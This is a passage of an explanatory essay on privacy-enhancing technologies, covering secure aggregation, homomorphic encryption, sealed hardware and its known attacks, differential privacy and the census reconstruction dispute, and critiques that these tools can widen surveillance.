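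Phones sometimes lose their signal during a round. If the third phone drops out before sending anything, the server receives only 14 and 3. These add up to 17 instead of the correct total, now 8, because they still include the third phone's masks, 7 and 2. To allow for this, each phone splits its secrets into pieces before the round begins and distributes them among the other phones. If a phone drops out, the remaining phones send the server enough pieces to rebuild the missing phone's masks and subtract them.

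This repair creates a new risk, which *Turbo-Aggregate* (2020) explains. The third phone may only have been slow, and if its 0 arrives after the server has rebuilt the 7 and the 2, the server can add them back and read the 9. Each phone therefore adds a second mask that it shares with nobody. The other phones help the server remove the private mask of a phone that finished, or the shared masks of one that dropped out, but never both for the same phone. A dishonest server could still tell some phones that Ruth's had finished and others that it had dropped out. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) describes the original protocol's safeguard against this, a round in which the phones sign the list of who is still taking part.

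The first practical version, which Bonawitz and colleagues published in 2017, becomes resource-intensive in large groups because every phone pairs with every other. A thousand phones form 499,500 pairs. According to *DisAgg* (2026), a 2020 successor pairs each phone with only a limited random set of others, so the server's workload grows slightly faster than the number of phones instead of roughly with its square.

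Secure aggregation keeps a curious server operator from learning Ruth's number as long as enough of the other participants are honest. If the owners of the first two phones help the operator, they can subtract 3 and 5 from 17 to get her 9. An operator who invents most of the participants can do this alone. Overlapping totals can also reveal her number, however well the masks work. If the total is 17 with Ruth and 8 without her, her number must be 9. Differential privacy is meant to address this problem by adding noise to what is published.

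### Comparing lists and splitting secrets

Secure aggregation is one kind of *secure multi-party computation*, cryptography that lets several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. Another kind, *private set intersection*, finds the entries that two lists have in common.

Suppose the pharmacy chain wants to check its applicants against a regulator's confidential list of pharmacists under investigation. The regulator won't share its list, and the chain shouldn't tell the regulator who has applied. Both use the same public rule to turn each name into a number, then calculate with the numbers as in the key exchange, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23.

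1. The chain's two applicants become 4 and 9. The chain raises both to its secret power, 3, and sends the results, 18 and 16.
2. The regulator raises these to its own secret power, 5, and returns 3 and 6.
3. The regulator's two names become 9 and 13. It raises both to the power 5 and sends 8 and 4.
4. The chain raises those to the power 3 and gets 6 and 18.

The number 6 appears on both sides because, as in the key exchange, the order of the two powers makes no difference. With realistic numbers, neither side can work backwards to the names that didn't match.

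How much the chain learns depends on the order of the regulator's reply. If the regulator returns 3 and 6 in the order it received the originals, the chain knows that its second applicant is under investigation. If it shuffles them, the chain learns only that one of the two is. Another variant adds up amounts attached to the matches, so that an advertiser can total the purchases of people who saw an advert, as in Google's matching of its records with Mastercard's. None of these versions checks that the lists are genuine. Unless the regulator limits how many names it will process, the chain could enter every pharmacist in the country, much as the Vienna researchers entered billions of phone numbers into WhatsApp.

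Secure computation can also run an AI model. Say Ruth's phone has to send the number 9 to a model that will multiply it by 3. The phone splits the 9 into two random-looking shares, 62 and 47, which add up to 109, or 9 if only the last two digits count. It sends one share to each of two servers run by different companies, so each server on its own sees only a random number. Each server multiplies its share by 3 and keeps the last two digits, giving 86 and 41. The phone adds these to get 127, keeps the last two digits and has 27, which is 3 × 9.

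The two servers can add secret numbers, or multiply them by known numbers, without exchanging messages. But a language model also has to multiply secret numbers together and compare them, which does require messages. Ma, Li and Schmid (2026), in *FuseFSS*, ran GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, over 128 tokens in 1.07 seconds. The servers exchanged 0.78 gigabytes during the run and needed nearly 12 gigabytes of key material, which has to be prepared beforehand and can be used only once.

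The computation is slower when the servers are far apart. Another small model took 1.15 seconds in the same tests, and the researchers projected almost ten seconds if the servers communicated over a wide-area network. The protection fails completely if the two companies combine their shares. Two servers owned by unrelated companies in different countries are harder to subpoena at once than two owned by one company in the same building, but they are likely to be slower.

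### Arithmetic on ciphertext

*Homomorphic encryption* needs only one server, which calculates on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A scheme that Pascal Paillier published in 1999 does this for addition. In a toy version, the public key is 15, and the private key depends on knowing that 15 is 3 × 5. Each calculation on encrypted numbers keeps only the remainder after division by 225, which is 15².

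1. Ruth's phone encrypts a 3. It picks a random number, 2, and computes (1 + 15 × 3) × 2¹⁵ mod 225 = 53.
2. It encrypts a 5 in the same way with another random number, 7: (1 + 15 × 5) × 7¹⁵ mod 225 = 193.
3. The server multiplies the two ciphertexts: 53 × 193 mod 225 = 104. It sends back the 104.
4. The phone raises 104 to the fourth power, which leaves 31. It subtracts 1, divides by 15 and multiplies by 4, and gets 8, which is 3 + 5.

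The server has added two numbers without access to either one. Unlike 15, real keys are hundreds of digits long, so nobody can factor them.

A *fully* homomorphic scheme, which Craig Gentry first constructed in 2009, can both add and multiply, which is enough in principle for any computation. It is attractive because it removes the need for the second company. Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cerium* that its confidentiality doesn't depend on trusting the hardware or software, or on several parties not colluding. They assume that the server follows the protocol, since encryption alone doesn't show that the answer is correct. The server still learns which model Ruth used, the length of her question and the number of tokens in the reply.

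Language models are poorly suited to this kind of arithmetic. The usual encryption scheme for them can only add, multiply and shift numbers, so programmers must approximate every other function with a polynomial. A ciphertext can also go through only a limited number of successive multiplications before the server must refresh it, a step called *bootstrapping*. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, found that this step takes about a thousand times as much computation as a multiplication. Jayashankar and colleagues needed 5,890 bootstraps to process one 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B, an openly available model with eight billion parameters.

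### What an encrypted answer costs

That run took 43 seconds on eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Without encryption, one B200 did the same work in 0.02 seconds, so encryption made it more than 2,000 times slower on eight times the hardware. Encoding Llama-3-8B's weights for encrypted arithmetic also expanded them to 112 terabytes, which the researchers then compressed to just under one terabyte.

Other groups have measured different parts of the job. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a single older H100 chip. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) focused on generating the tokens after the prompt, one at a time. For secure computation with several servers, *From Models to Services* (2026) cites PUMA, the first such system tested on a model with seven billion parameters.

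| System | Protection | Work done | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA | Three servers | 7-billion-parameter model, one token | About 5 minutes |
| Ma and colleagues | Two servers | GPT-2, one pass over 128 tokens | 1.07 seconds |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | Homomorphic, eight B200s | Llama-3-8B, 128-token prompt | 43 seconds |
| Fan and colleagues | Homomorphic, one H100 | Llama-3-8B, 128-token prompt | 366 seconds |
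| Yu and colleagues | Homomorphic, GPU | Llama-3-8B, each further token | Under 100 seconds |
| Kanpak and Unat | Homomorphic, one H100, user offline | GPT-2, each further token | 544 seconds |

At 100 seconds a token, a 100-word answer (roughly 130 tokens) would take about three and a half hours. In most of these systems, the user's device must also stay connected to decrypt each result, choose the next token and encrypt it. Kanpak and Unat moved that step to the server so that the user could send a question and disconnect, but their system spent 4,630 seconds on the prompt and then 544 seconds on the first token.

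Encrypted computation is getting faster quickly. Jayashankar and colleagues estimate that they processed the Llama prompt about 86 times faster than the closest earlier work. But a person who wants privacy while using an eight-billion-parameter model can already run it on a good laptop, as Buterin did with a larger model. Encryption is worth the wait mainly when the owner won't release the model or when the user needs one too large to run at home, though encrypted computation can't yet handle models that large.

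Jayashankar and colleagues accept that tens of seconds is too slow for most interactive services, and suggest using the method for work that can wait. A hospital could send encrypted genetic data to an outside company's disease model, and a law firm could search a client's documents without handing them over. These are sensible uses, but as *From Models to Services* points out, all these cryptographic methods require the model's provider to run the protocol, so Ruth can't use one with an existing chatbot on her own.

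### Sealed hardware

Technology companies have mostly chosen a faster method. A *trusted execution environment* is a part of a processor, or a whole virtual machine, that hardware seals off from the rest of the computer and from the people who run it. The data is decrypted only inside, where the model runs at close to its normal speed. Ruth's phone needs some evidence that it is talking to such a machine and not an ordinary server, and gets it through *attestation*:

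1. As the server starts, it computes a short fingerprint of the software it is loading.
2. The chip signs the fingerprint with a key that only a genuine chip should hold.
3. The phone checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those of approved software.
4. If they match, the phone encrypts Ruth's request so that only the sealed environment can decrypt it.
5. The sealed environment computes the answer and encrypts it for the phone. The machine's own operating system, and an administrator logged into it, see only ciphertext.

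Sealed hardware is the industry's answer to Whittaker's objection to AI assistants that read encrypted messages. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), a technical brief, lists end-to-end encrypted messages and the contents of the screen among the data the service might process. Phones connect to the service through relays run by other companies, which hide the phones' internet addresses. A separate server checks each device and issues an anonymous token, so the request doesn't identify the user. Google also says that administrators have no access to user data, even in an emergency, and that the system discards the data when the session ends.

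At launch, users had to trust Google for much of this. A client checked that a server held a secret key, which Google's internal systems issued to machines that had passed the company's own checks. An outside auditor reviewed the design, and Google published fingerprints of the software, but it left for later a way for independent experts to inspect the attestation evidence itself.

Apple had introduced a similar service, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024, at first only on its own chips in its own data centres. In June 2026 it announced that the most demanding features of its AI would run in Google's data centres on Nvidia chips. Stan (2026), in *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC*, reported that the new Siri assistant uses a customized version of Google's Gemini model. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* keeps the five requirements the company had set for its own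 machines:

- A server retains nothing from a request after answering it.
- The technology itself must enforce the privacy guarantees.
- No administrator has special access while the system is running.
- An attacker cannot single out one person's requests.
- Outside researchers can check the software.

Apple publishes all of that software for inspection, which helps protect against governments as well as thieves. If a court secretly ordered Apple to copy Ruth's requests, Apple would have to run different software, and Ruth's phone should refuse any version missing from the public log. Apple could publish the altered version or shut the service down, but it would struggle to comply in secret. An openly announced order would be harder to resist.

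Meta built a comparable system, Private Processing, for WhatsApp in 2025. It lets Meta's AI summarize unread messages and suggest replies, and Meta says neither it nor WhatsApp can read the messages. These three companies have brought sealed hardware to far more people than any encrypted language model has reached. Google also combines sealed hardware with federated methods, using sealed machines to gather data from individual devices and release only statistics with noise added.

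### How researchers have broken the seals

A sealed environment is only as secure as its chip, and researchers broke several such environments in 2025 and 2026. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that place a small device between a server's memory modules and their slots. Their discoverers say TEE.fail costs under $1,000 and Battering RAM about $50.

Both exploit a shortcut in how these chips encrypt memory. Under a given key, the same data at the same memory address always produces the same ciphertext. One attack works out secrets from repeated ciphertext, while the other makes the processor treat several addresses as one place in memory. Intel once sold a version for personal computers that resisted such attacks by changing the ciphertext on every write, but discontinued it, partly because it was slow. Fixing current server chips would require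 a new encryption engine inside the processor, which *TEE Anchor* considers unrealistic to wait for in 2026.

The stranger and the recruiter in Ruth's story can't get into a data centre and open a server, but the company that owns it can, as can a government that forces the company to cooperate. Sealed hardware was supposed to remove the need to trust either of them. Google's brief cites physical security as the safeguard, but Google's own employees provide that security. So sealed hardware protects a user fairly well from a hacker or a rogue administrator, but much less well from a company that sets out to cheat.

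Other attacks use only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports one that extracted a root secret from one generation of AMD's server chips. The chip derives its attestation keys from this secret, so someone who has it can make a machine with old, vulnerable software pass for an up-to-date one. Ruth's phone would check the signature, find it valid and send her messages to that machine. Google's service used AMD's sealed environments at launch, though that alone doesn't show that this attack would have worked there.

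Apple's system had an ordinary flaw. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes how someone able to supply a server's start-up configuration could write files with full privileges and redirect the server's activity records to their own machine. In the published code, a function meant to check part of that configuration was empty. A researcher at Sentry, a security company, found the flaw using the test environment that Apple gives to outsiders, and Apple paid $150,000 for the discovery. This is good evidence that publishing the software works, but also that two years of publication had not been enough to make it safe.

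Apple says it does not rely on sealed hardware alone to stop someone with privileged access. It keeps a permanent ledger of every Google machine in the service. Where a compromised component could leak user data, it also requires attestation based on hardware from at least two independent companies, so an attacker who extracts one maker's keys still has to defeat the other's. This is sound engineering, but it provides a weaker guarantee than mathematical secrecy. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

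### Who chooses the computation

All of these methods hide inputs, but whoever designs the computation still decides what it reveals, to whom and for what purpose, and can change those decisions later. Google's 2025 brief said attackers "cannot access past data" because data is deleted after each session. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (September 2026) announced a persistent memory for the same service, designed to work across a user's devices. Memory makes an assistant more useful, but it also means an attacker could reach past data if the protections around it fail.

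The assistants are also built to aggregate personal data. Sullivan (2026), in *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence*, writes that the new Siri needs deep access to personal data that Apple had walled off for years. Ang and Jiang (2026), in *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI*, introduce a sealed vault on Android phones for data that may include a "knowledge graph" joining a person's emails, messages, calendar and activity across apps. On Ruth's phone, such a graph would connect the clinic's appointments with the messages to her sister and the swapped shifts, and would support a much better inference than the one the recruiter's agent made from scraps. The vault is designed to protect the graph even if an attacker takes over the phone's operating system. Ruth may be glad to have an assistant that can use all this information, but her phone now holds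 a new profile of her, and its safety depends on which programs the phone's maker allows to query it.

Companies can find new uses for such data without breaching the sealed hardware. In October 2026, *Google will target ads based on Gmail, Photos data* (Sattelberg, 2026) reported that Google would use people's email and photographs to target advertising if they switched on a feature called Personal Intelligence. Sealed hardware could run that ad targeting as easily as it could summarize a meeting. Attestation can prove which program processed Ruth's data, but not that the program served her interests.

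Strong privacy for a model's users can also protect those who use it against other people. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that private inference may hinder the monitoring of abuse, because the provider can't read prompts to check for harmful ones. They suggest controlling who gets access, limiting how much each customer can do and auditing results where the system reveals them. If Ruth's recruiter used such a service, the provider could not see that the agent was investigating an applicant's fertility.

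The recruiter could even use all of these tools. The broker, the running club and the forum could each send encrypted records to a sealed machine, which would match them, estimate the chance that an applicant is trying to have a child and delete everything except the score. Ruth would still be dropped from the shortlist, even though no employee of any of these organizations had read any record about her.

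## The case for adding noise: differential privacy and what it does not promise

Secure computation can hide every input and still give a secret away in the answer, as when a total of 17 with Ruth and 8 without her reveals her 9. Published statistics have the same problem, and grouping small numbers together does not reliably solve it. Dwork, in *An American privacy emergency*, a 2026 blog post that six other researchers also signed, describes a county with two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The statistics office wants to hide how many people each business employs, so it publishes only sums. With invented figures, they might be:

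- both beer businesses in North Bend: 19
- both beer businesses in South Bend: 25
- both breweries: 32
- the two publicly owned companies, which are North Bend's brewery and South Bend's bottler: 17

The last two sums add up to 49. Together they count the workers at North Bend's brewery twice and those at each South Bend business once, so subtracting South Bend's total of 25 leaves 24, which is twice the brewery's workforce. The brewery therefore employs 12 people, and the other three businesses must employ 7, 20 and 5, although nobody could work out any of these figures from one sum alone.

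Adding a small random number, or *noise*, to each sum would have spoiled this calculation. In 2006, Cynthia Dwork, a computer scientist now at Harvard, and three other researchers published a way to measure how much protection a given amount of noise provides.

### A limit on what one person's data can change

*Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what an organization publishes. Take two datasets, *D* and *D*′, that are identical except for one person's record, and a procedure *M* that computes a result from a dataset using some randomness. *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results *S*:

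Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

Any result is at most e^ε times as likely with Ruth's real record in the data as with a different record in its place. ε (epsilon) measures the privacy loss. When ε is zero, the result cannot depend on anyone's data, so it is perfectly private but useless. The maximum ratio is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, 2.7 when ε is 1, and 148 when ε is 5.

Survey researchers have used *randomised response*, a method that meets this definition, since the 1960s. Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 pharmacists whether they have ever taken medicines from work. Each pharmacist tosses a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and say yes for heads and no for tails.

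1. A pharmacist who has taken medicines says yes with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.
2. A pharmacist who has not says yes with probability 1/4.
3. A yes is therefore three times as likely from the first as from the second, and a no is three times as likely from the second. So e^ε = 3, and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.
4. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 say yes. If the true share is *p*, the expected share of yeses is 1/4 + *p*/2. Setting this equal to 0.4 gives *p* = 0.3, so the estimate is 30%.

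The researcher learns the rate but not much about Ruth. If the researcher thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance she had taken medicines, the odds were 1 to 9. A yes from her triples them to 3 to 9, a chance of 25%. That one answer can't multiply the odds by more than three, whatever the researcher learns from other sources. Removing names offers no such assurance, as Sweeney showed when she matched hospital records to a voter list.

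The method reduces accuracy. If the 1,000 pharmacists are a random sample of the profession, an estimate from truthful answers would usually fall within 3 percentage points of the real rate, and one from the coin tosses within about 6. A trusted office can be much more accurate if it collects true answers and adds noise only to the total. At the same ε, its count of the 300 would be off by about one person on average, compared with about 20 for the coins. But the office then holds 1,000 true answers, which a thief or a prosecutor could obtain. Engineers face the same choice in federated training, where either the phones or the server can add the noise.

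### Ten answers, ten publishers

Privacy losses add up, a property called *composition*. If Ruth answers ten such questions, tossing new coins each time, her total ε can reach about 11, and the likelihood ratio can reach 3¹⁰, or 59,049. A single fact is most exposed when a researcher asks the same question all ten times. A researcher who initially thought there was a 1% chance that Ruth had taken medicines would be 99.8% sure after ten yeses. Ten unrelated questions reveal far less about each fact, but the likelihood ratio for the whole profile can still reach 59,049.

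A publisher can therefore set a maximum total ε, called a *privacy budget*, and stop answering questions when it runs out. The publisher has to stop at some point because, as Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues (2023) explain in *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment*, data supporting accurate answers to arbitrarily many questions is mathematically equivalent to the confidential data. This is true of every method of protection, and differential privacy just requires the publisher to track the total privacy loss.

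Aggregation undermines the budget because it draws on many publishers. Ruth's hospital, her phone company and eight others might each release statistics about her at an ε of 1.1, and each could truthfully describe its own release as well protected. If an agent combines all ten, the bound on her total privacy loss rises to an ε of 11. The agent can also use the running club's results, which the club publishes without noise. The publishers share no common budget, so nobody can refuse the tenth release or even know that it is the tenth.

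An ε also means little until the publisher says what unit of data it covers. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, trained with differential privacy. Its ε is at most 2, with an extra allowance of about one in ten billion. But the guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens in the training text, and a prolific writer's work may fill many sequences. If Ruth's forum posts filled fifty, the guarantee for everything she wrote would have an ε of 100, which is no protection in practice. Google judged the model about as useful as models trained without noise about five years earlier.

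Some demonstrations provide even less evidence about real people. *Technical Case Study of Privacy-Enhancing Technologies (PETs) for Public Health* (Laddha, Mikhailov and Stewart, 2026) describes a contest to track epidemics using card payments under differential privacy. The organizers made up the payment records, so no cardholder's privacy was at stake. They also built the pandemic's effect on spending into the data, so the contest could not show that noisy records of real payments would predict anything.

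### The smoker who stayed out of the study

Differential privacy does not protect people from harm caused by a study's findings, a limit its inventors state openly. Dwork's usual illustration is a medical study showing that smoking causes cancer. An insurer reads the study and raises the premiums of a man it knows to smoke. The study costs him money whether or not he took part, because the insurer would have learned practically the same thing from the other participants. Differential privacy guarantees only that joining the study will make little difference to what anyone learns about him.

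Jarmin and colleagues, most of them at the US Census Bureau, do not think statisticians should count it as a breach of confidentiality when a general conclusion drawn from published data reveals something about a person. Agencies publish data so that people can draw such conclusions, and a study that revealed nothing about anyone outside it would be pointless. The group accepts that these conclusions can be harmful, but does not blame the method that protected the data. It does see a breach when a finding depends on a few people's records. If a dataset reveals that all ten 43-year-old Asian Hispanic men in one ZIP code have cancer, it has exposed those men, even if nobody has named them.

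The distinction is hard to see from Ruth's side. A health app could train a model on a million women's records, with plenty of noise, and find that women who drop out of races and swap early shifts are often having fertility treatment. The recruiter could then enter what the agent had found about Ruth into that model. She would lose the job even though she has never used the app and had no data to withhold. People who call this a privacy harm care about what the recruiter now believes about her and does with that belief, wherever the evidence came from. The objection also applies to groups. One reader of Dwork's post pointed out that a politician could still use noisy figures to find and split up a mostly Black district.

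The definition makes sense as a rule for statisticians, since the alternative is to stop publishing findings. But it covers only part of what the recruiter's agent did. Noise can stop the agent from extracting Ruth's record from published statistics, but not from applying general patterns to facts it found elsewhere.

### Rebuilding the 2010 census

The American census has been the main test of differential privacy and the subject of the main dispute about it. Federal law forbids the Census Bureau from publishing anything that identifies an individual's answers. In 2010 the Bureau protected people mainly by swapping some households' records between places before it compiled its tables. It then published more than 150 billion statistics, many of them for single blocks, some of which had one resident. It treated individual records as much riskier, so it released only a 10% sample of them and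 did not identify any area with fewer than 100,000 people.

*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the tables could be turned back into records. As in the brewery example, every published number is an equation that the unknown records must satisfy. For one Alabama block with 16 residents, only one set of 16 records fit the tables of age, sex, race and ethnicity. Anyone who knew that a 68-year-old man lived there could find his record and learn that the census file listed him as white and not Hispanic.

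The researchers did the same for the whole country with commercial optimization software, using 34 of the 180 sets of tables. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one set of records fit the tables, with most adults' ages given as ranges. An outsider can prove this from public data alone. When the researchers left out two of the tables, the number of people in such blocks fell to 83 million, so an attacker who used more than 34 sets could expect to do better.

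The rebuilt records had no names. To add them, the researchers matched block, sex and age against files bought from four data companies. In a separate test, they matched against details from the census itself, to imitate a better-informed attacker. Only 37% of the companies' records agreed with the census on who lived where and on each person's sex and age group.

The most telling test covered people who were the only ones of their sex and age group on their block and whose race or ethnicity differed from the most common one there. Guessing the block's most common race or ethnicity would be wrong for all of them. The attack inferred race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy for 3.4 million such people in the exactly rebuilt blocks.

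The researchers chose race, which neighbours usually know already, as an illustration. They argue that the same method could reveal a same-sex marriage, an adopted child or more tenants than a lease allows, but they did not try this.

### The critics and the replies

The Bureau's researchers had earlier claimed to re-identify 179 million people, 58% of the population. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, each attaching different identities to the records. The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper compared the attack with guesswork. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (2022) describes how they filled imaginary blocks with people of random age and sex. They assumed that a guess at race and ethnicity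 would be right 78% of the time, the average share of residents who belong to their block's majority. On average, 41% of the records matched, compared with 45% in the Bureau's attack.

Abowd and colleagues answered Muralidhar by calculating how much any two reconstructions could differ. They could not differ at all for the 97 million people, and across the country at most 20.1% of records could differ. Abowd and colleagues dismissed the demographers' match rate as inflated because the simulation let one record match several others. A national average is also a poor test, since most people resemble their neighbours, which makes their answers easy to guess.

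The critics were right to distrust the 179 million figure, which included many people whose race an attacker could have guessed anyway. Their simulation has little bearing on the 3.4 million, for whom such guessing fails every time. An outsider would still have needed accurate names, addresses and ages, which were harder to buy in 2010 than in 2020. And only the Bureau, which was defending its new policy, could check the inferences against people's real answers.

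### The noise in the 2020 census

For the 2020 census, whose results came out in 2021, the Bureau published exact state populations, which determine each state's seats in Congress. It used differential privacy for the detailed tables that states use to draw voting districts. It set ε at about 17 for the data on people in those tables, after raising it in response to complaints from users about the accuracy of trial versions. In the worst case, that allows a likelihood ratio of about 28 million. This is a very weak formal guarantee, though real attackers may learn far less than the bound allows. Abowd and colleagues report that the noise defeated their kind of attack, and that the alternatives either failed to do so or damaged the redistricting data too much. Abowd was partly judging his own work, since he had led the system's adoption as the Bureau's chief scientist.

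Alabama sued to block the noise, but Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reports that the case was eventually dropped and that states across the country drew their maps from the noisy data. The noise was a bigger problem for small places. Another reader of Dwork's post found 17 Native Americans in the 2020 figures for Kiryas Joel, a Hasidic Jewish village in New York, and nobody outside the Bureau can tell whether those people exist or are noise.

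The swapping used in 2010 also altered data, but the Bureau kept its method secret, and Jarmin and colleagues say many users never realized the figures had changed. For 2020 the Bureau published its code, so researchers can at least estimate the error. *An Examination of the Alleged Privacy Threats of Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction* (2023), which takes the critics' side, points out that the Bureau decided against using differential privacy for its large annual survey, the American Community Survey, for the foreseeable future. Jarmin and colleagues concede that differential privacy is hard to apply to surveys with complex weighting.

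### The ban on noise and the 2030 census

The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that took effect on 4 June, bans noise from everything the Census Bureau publishes from then on. The Bureau must instead make its figures coarser by rounding or grouping them, and may withhold them only as a last resort. The Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) counts record swapping and synthetic data as noise, so the Bureau can't go back to its 2010 method either.

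The department argues that noise made official statistics less accurate and less trusted. A spokesperson condemned its "indiscriminate use" but did not answer when NPR asked for examples. *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026) describes better arguments made at a statisticians' meeting in August. One was that users can see when a figure is rounded or missing, but they can't see noise. Another was that the Bureau's staff had long presented the choice of ε as technical when it was really a decision about how much risk to accept. That criticism is fair, because statisticians can calculate what an ε of 17 permits, but they can't calculate whether the public should accept it.

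Dwork uses the brewery example to answer the claim that coarser figures are safe. Figures coarse enough to resist such calculations would lose much of their detail. Abowd told NPR that most political mapmakers would probably find the resulting redistricting data unusable, and Beth Jarosz of Georgetown University warned that the Bureau might be unable to publish data for counties with only a couple of hundred people. The Association of Public Data Users expects less privacy, less usable data, or both (*Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)*, 2026).

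Dwork and her co-signers also see a political motive. They quote the Center for Renewing America, a group founded by the White House budget director, which complained that differential privacy would make it "impossible to ascertain the status of individuals" even if the census asked about citizenship. The law already forbids publishing an individual's answers, so the group is objecting to the noise because it protects those answers. Hardy (2026) reports in *Counted* that the budget office is reviewing a citizenship question for 2030. If the Bureau then published exact block tables that included citizenship, an attacker could try to recover each person's status the way Abowd and colleagues recovered race.

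One advantage of noise over a legal promise is that nobody can remove it once the tables are published. Another reply to Dwork's post pointed out that in 1942 Congress suspended census confidentiality by statute, and officials used census data to help find Japanese Americans to intern. But noise in published tables doesn't protect anyone from a government that opens the Bureau's own files, which only the law protects.

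The Bureau's leaders say they are not discontinuing any products and that exposing individual answers remains unacceptable. They have not said how they will measure that risk without an ε. A separate lawsuit over the 2020 census, which originally targeted its use of differential privacy, is on appeal at the Supreme Court after lower-court dismissals in February and July, according to Loyola Law School's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick*. For 2030, the Bureau plans to release trial data in the second half of 2027 and make decisions in 2028 based on public comments. A new president could revoke the order in January 2029, but that would leave only about fourteen months before the count.

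## The objection that privacy tools can extend surveillance

Some critics argue that people could end up under closer surveillance even if encryption, secure computation and added noise all work as designed and nobody reads a record they shouldn't. Their concern is that organizations would combine data they would otherwise have kept apart. Yew, Qin and Venkatasubramanian (2024) set out this argument in detail in *You Still See Me*. They are not hostile to the technology. One has written code for differential privacy, and another has built and deployed systems for secure multi-party computation.

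Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Privacy laws mostly cover *personal data*, which usually means information that identifies someone or could help to do so. The easier it is to identify people from the data, the more duties its holder has.
2. Most of those duties end once data stops being personal. PETs can put data into a form that arguably falls outside the law.
3. Companies can then run joint analyses that the law, or the fear of breaking it, would have prevented.
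4. Those analyses show more and more about how people behave, although every record stays confidential.

Companies do have this incentive. Yew and colleagues cite a 2022 talk in which the head of Meta's private computation team said growing data regulation was one reason the company was enthusiastic about PETs for measuring advertising.

PETs can also make it unclear who is responsible for the data. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a *controller* decides why and how to use personal data and owes duties to the people it concerns. In federated learning, the raw data never leaves Ruth Kessel's phone, so a company might argue that it has collected nothing and that Ruth is the controller of her own data. A developer can also have a cloud provider train a model on data that the provider handles only in encrypted form, and each can then claim that the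 other is responsible. Similar disputes have already arisen without any special cryptography. According to complaints in the EU, Microsoft set the terms on which it handled school data but labelled the school districts as controllers, which left them with auditing duties they often lacked the expertise to carry out.

*Protecting the ‘Privacy’ in Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Murphy and Shrishak, 2026) objects to how engineers define privacy. In secure multi-party computation, privacy means that each party learns only its output. This defines confidentiality precisely, but the legal right to privacy is broader. The European Court of Human Rights has held that people keep a right to private life even in information compiled from public sources. The file on Ruth's races and forum posts could therefore violate that right even if it revealed no secrets.

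Both groups of critics want to judge a use of data by more than who can read it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum published one way to do this in 2004, a theory called *contextual integrity*. Under this theory, a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting in which people gave the information. Ruth expects her bank to know what she spent at a shoe shop, because it has to pay the shop. She doesn't expect the purchase to help an advertising company set its prices. Encrypting the record changes what the advertising company can read but not what Ruth agreed to. A participant in one survey of attitudes to these tools, quoted by Yew and colleagues, said more bluntly that "if there's privacy, then you're not using my data".

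### Google, Mastercard and the price of an advert

In 2017 Google gave some American advertisers a tool called Store Sales Measurement, which showed whether online adverts led to purchases in physical shops. *Google and Mastercard cut a secret ad deal to track retail sales* (2018), a Bloomberg report reprinted in The Star, revealed that the tool relied partly on Mastercard transaction data that Google had paid for. Finextra put the price in the millions of dollars. The companies had never told the public about the deal, so most of Mastercard's two billion cardholders did not know about it.

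The tool counted a purchase only if the customer clicked the advert while logged into Google and bought within 30 days of seeing it, according to Engadget's *Google and Mastercard reportedly teamed up to track offline sales (update)* (2018). Google had said its partners gave it access to about 70% of American credit and debit cards.

*On Deploying Secure Computing*, by Ion, Kreuter and colleagues, describes a protocol Google deployed for this kind of calculation. It is the variant of private set intersection that adds up the amounts attached to the matches. The two parties learn only that total and the number of matches.

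Suppose that 1,000 people click an advert for running shoes and 40 of them, including Ruth, then spend a total of $4,800 at the shop. The protocol reveals the number of buyers and their total spending. The advertiser can work out that 4% of the clicks led to a sale and that the average buyer spent $120, without learning that Ruth was one of them. If Ruth had been the only buyer, the total would have revealed how much she spent, so the system has to withhold results for very small groups.

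In July 2017 the advocacy group EPIC complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that purchases reveal people's health and private lives, and that nobody outside Google could check Google's privacy protection. The Los Angeles Times (2017) reported that Google had not disclosed its formula. EPIC believed it was based on a system called CryptDB. In 2015 researchers had broken into a healthcare database protected by CryptDB and obtained more than half of its records.

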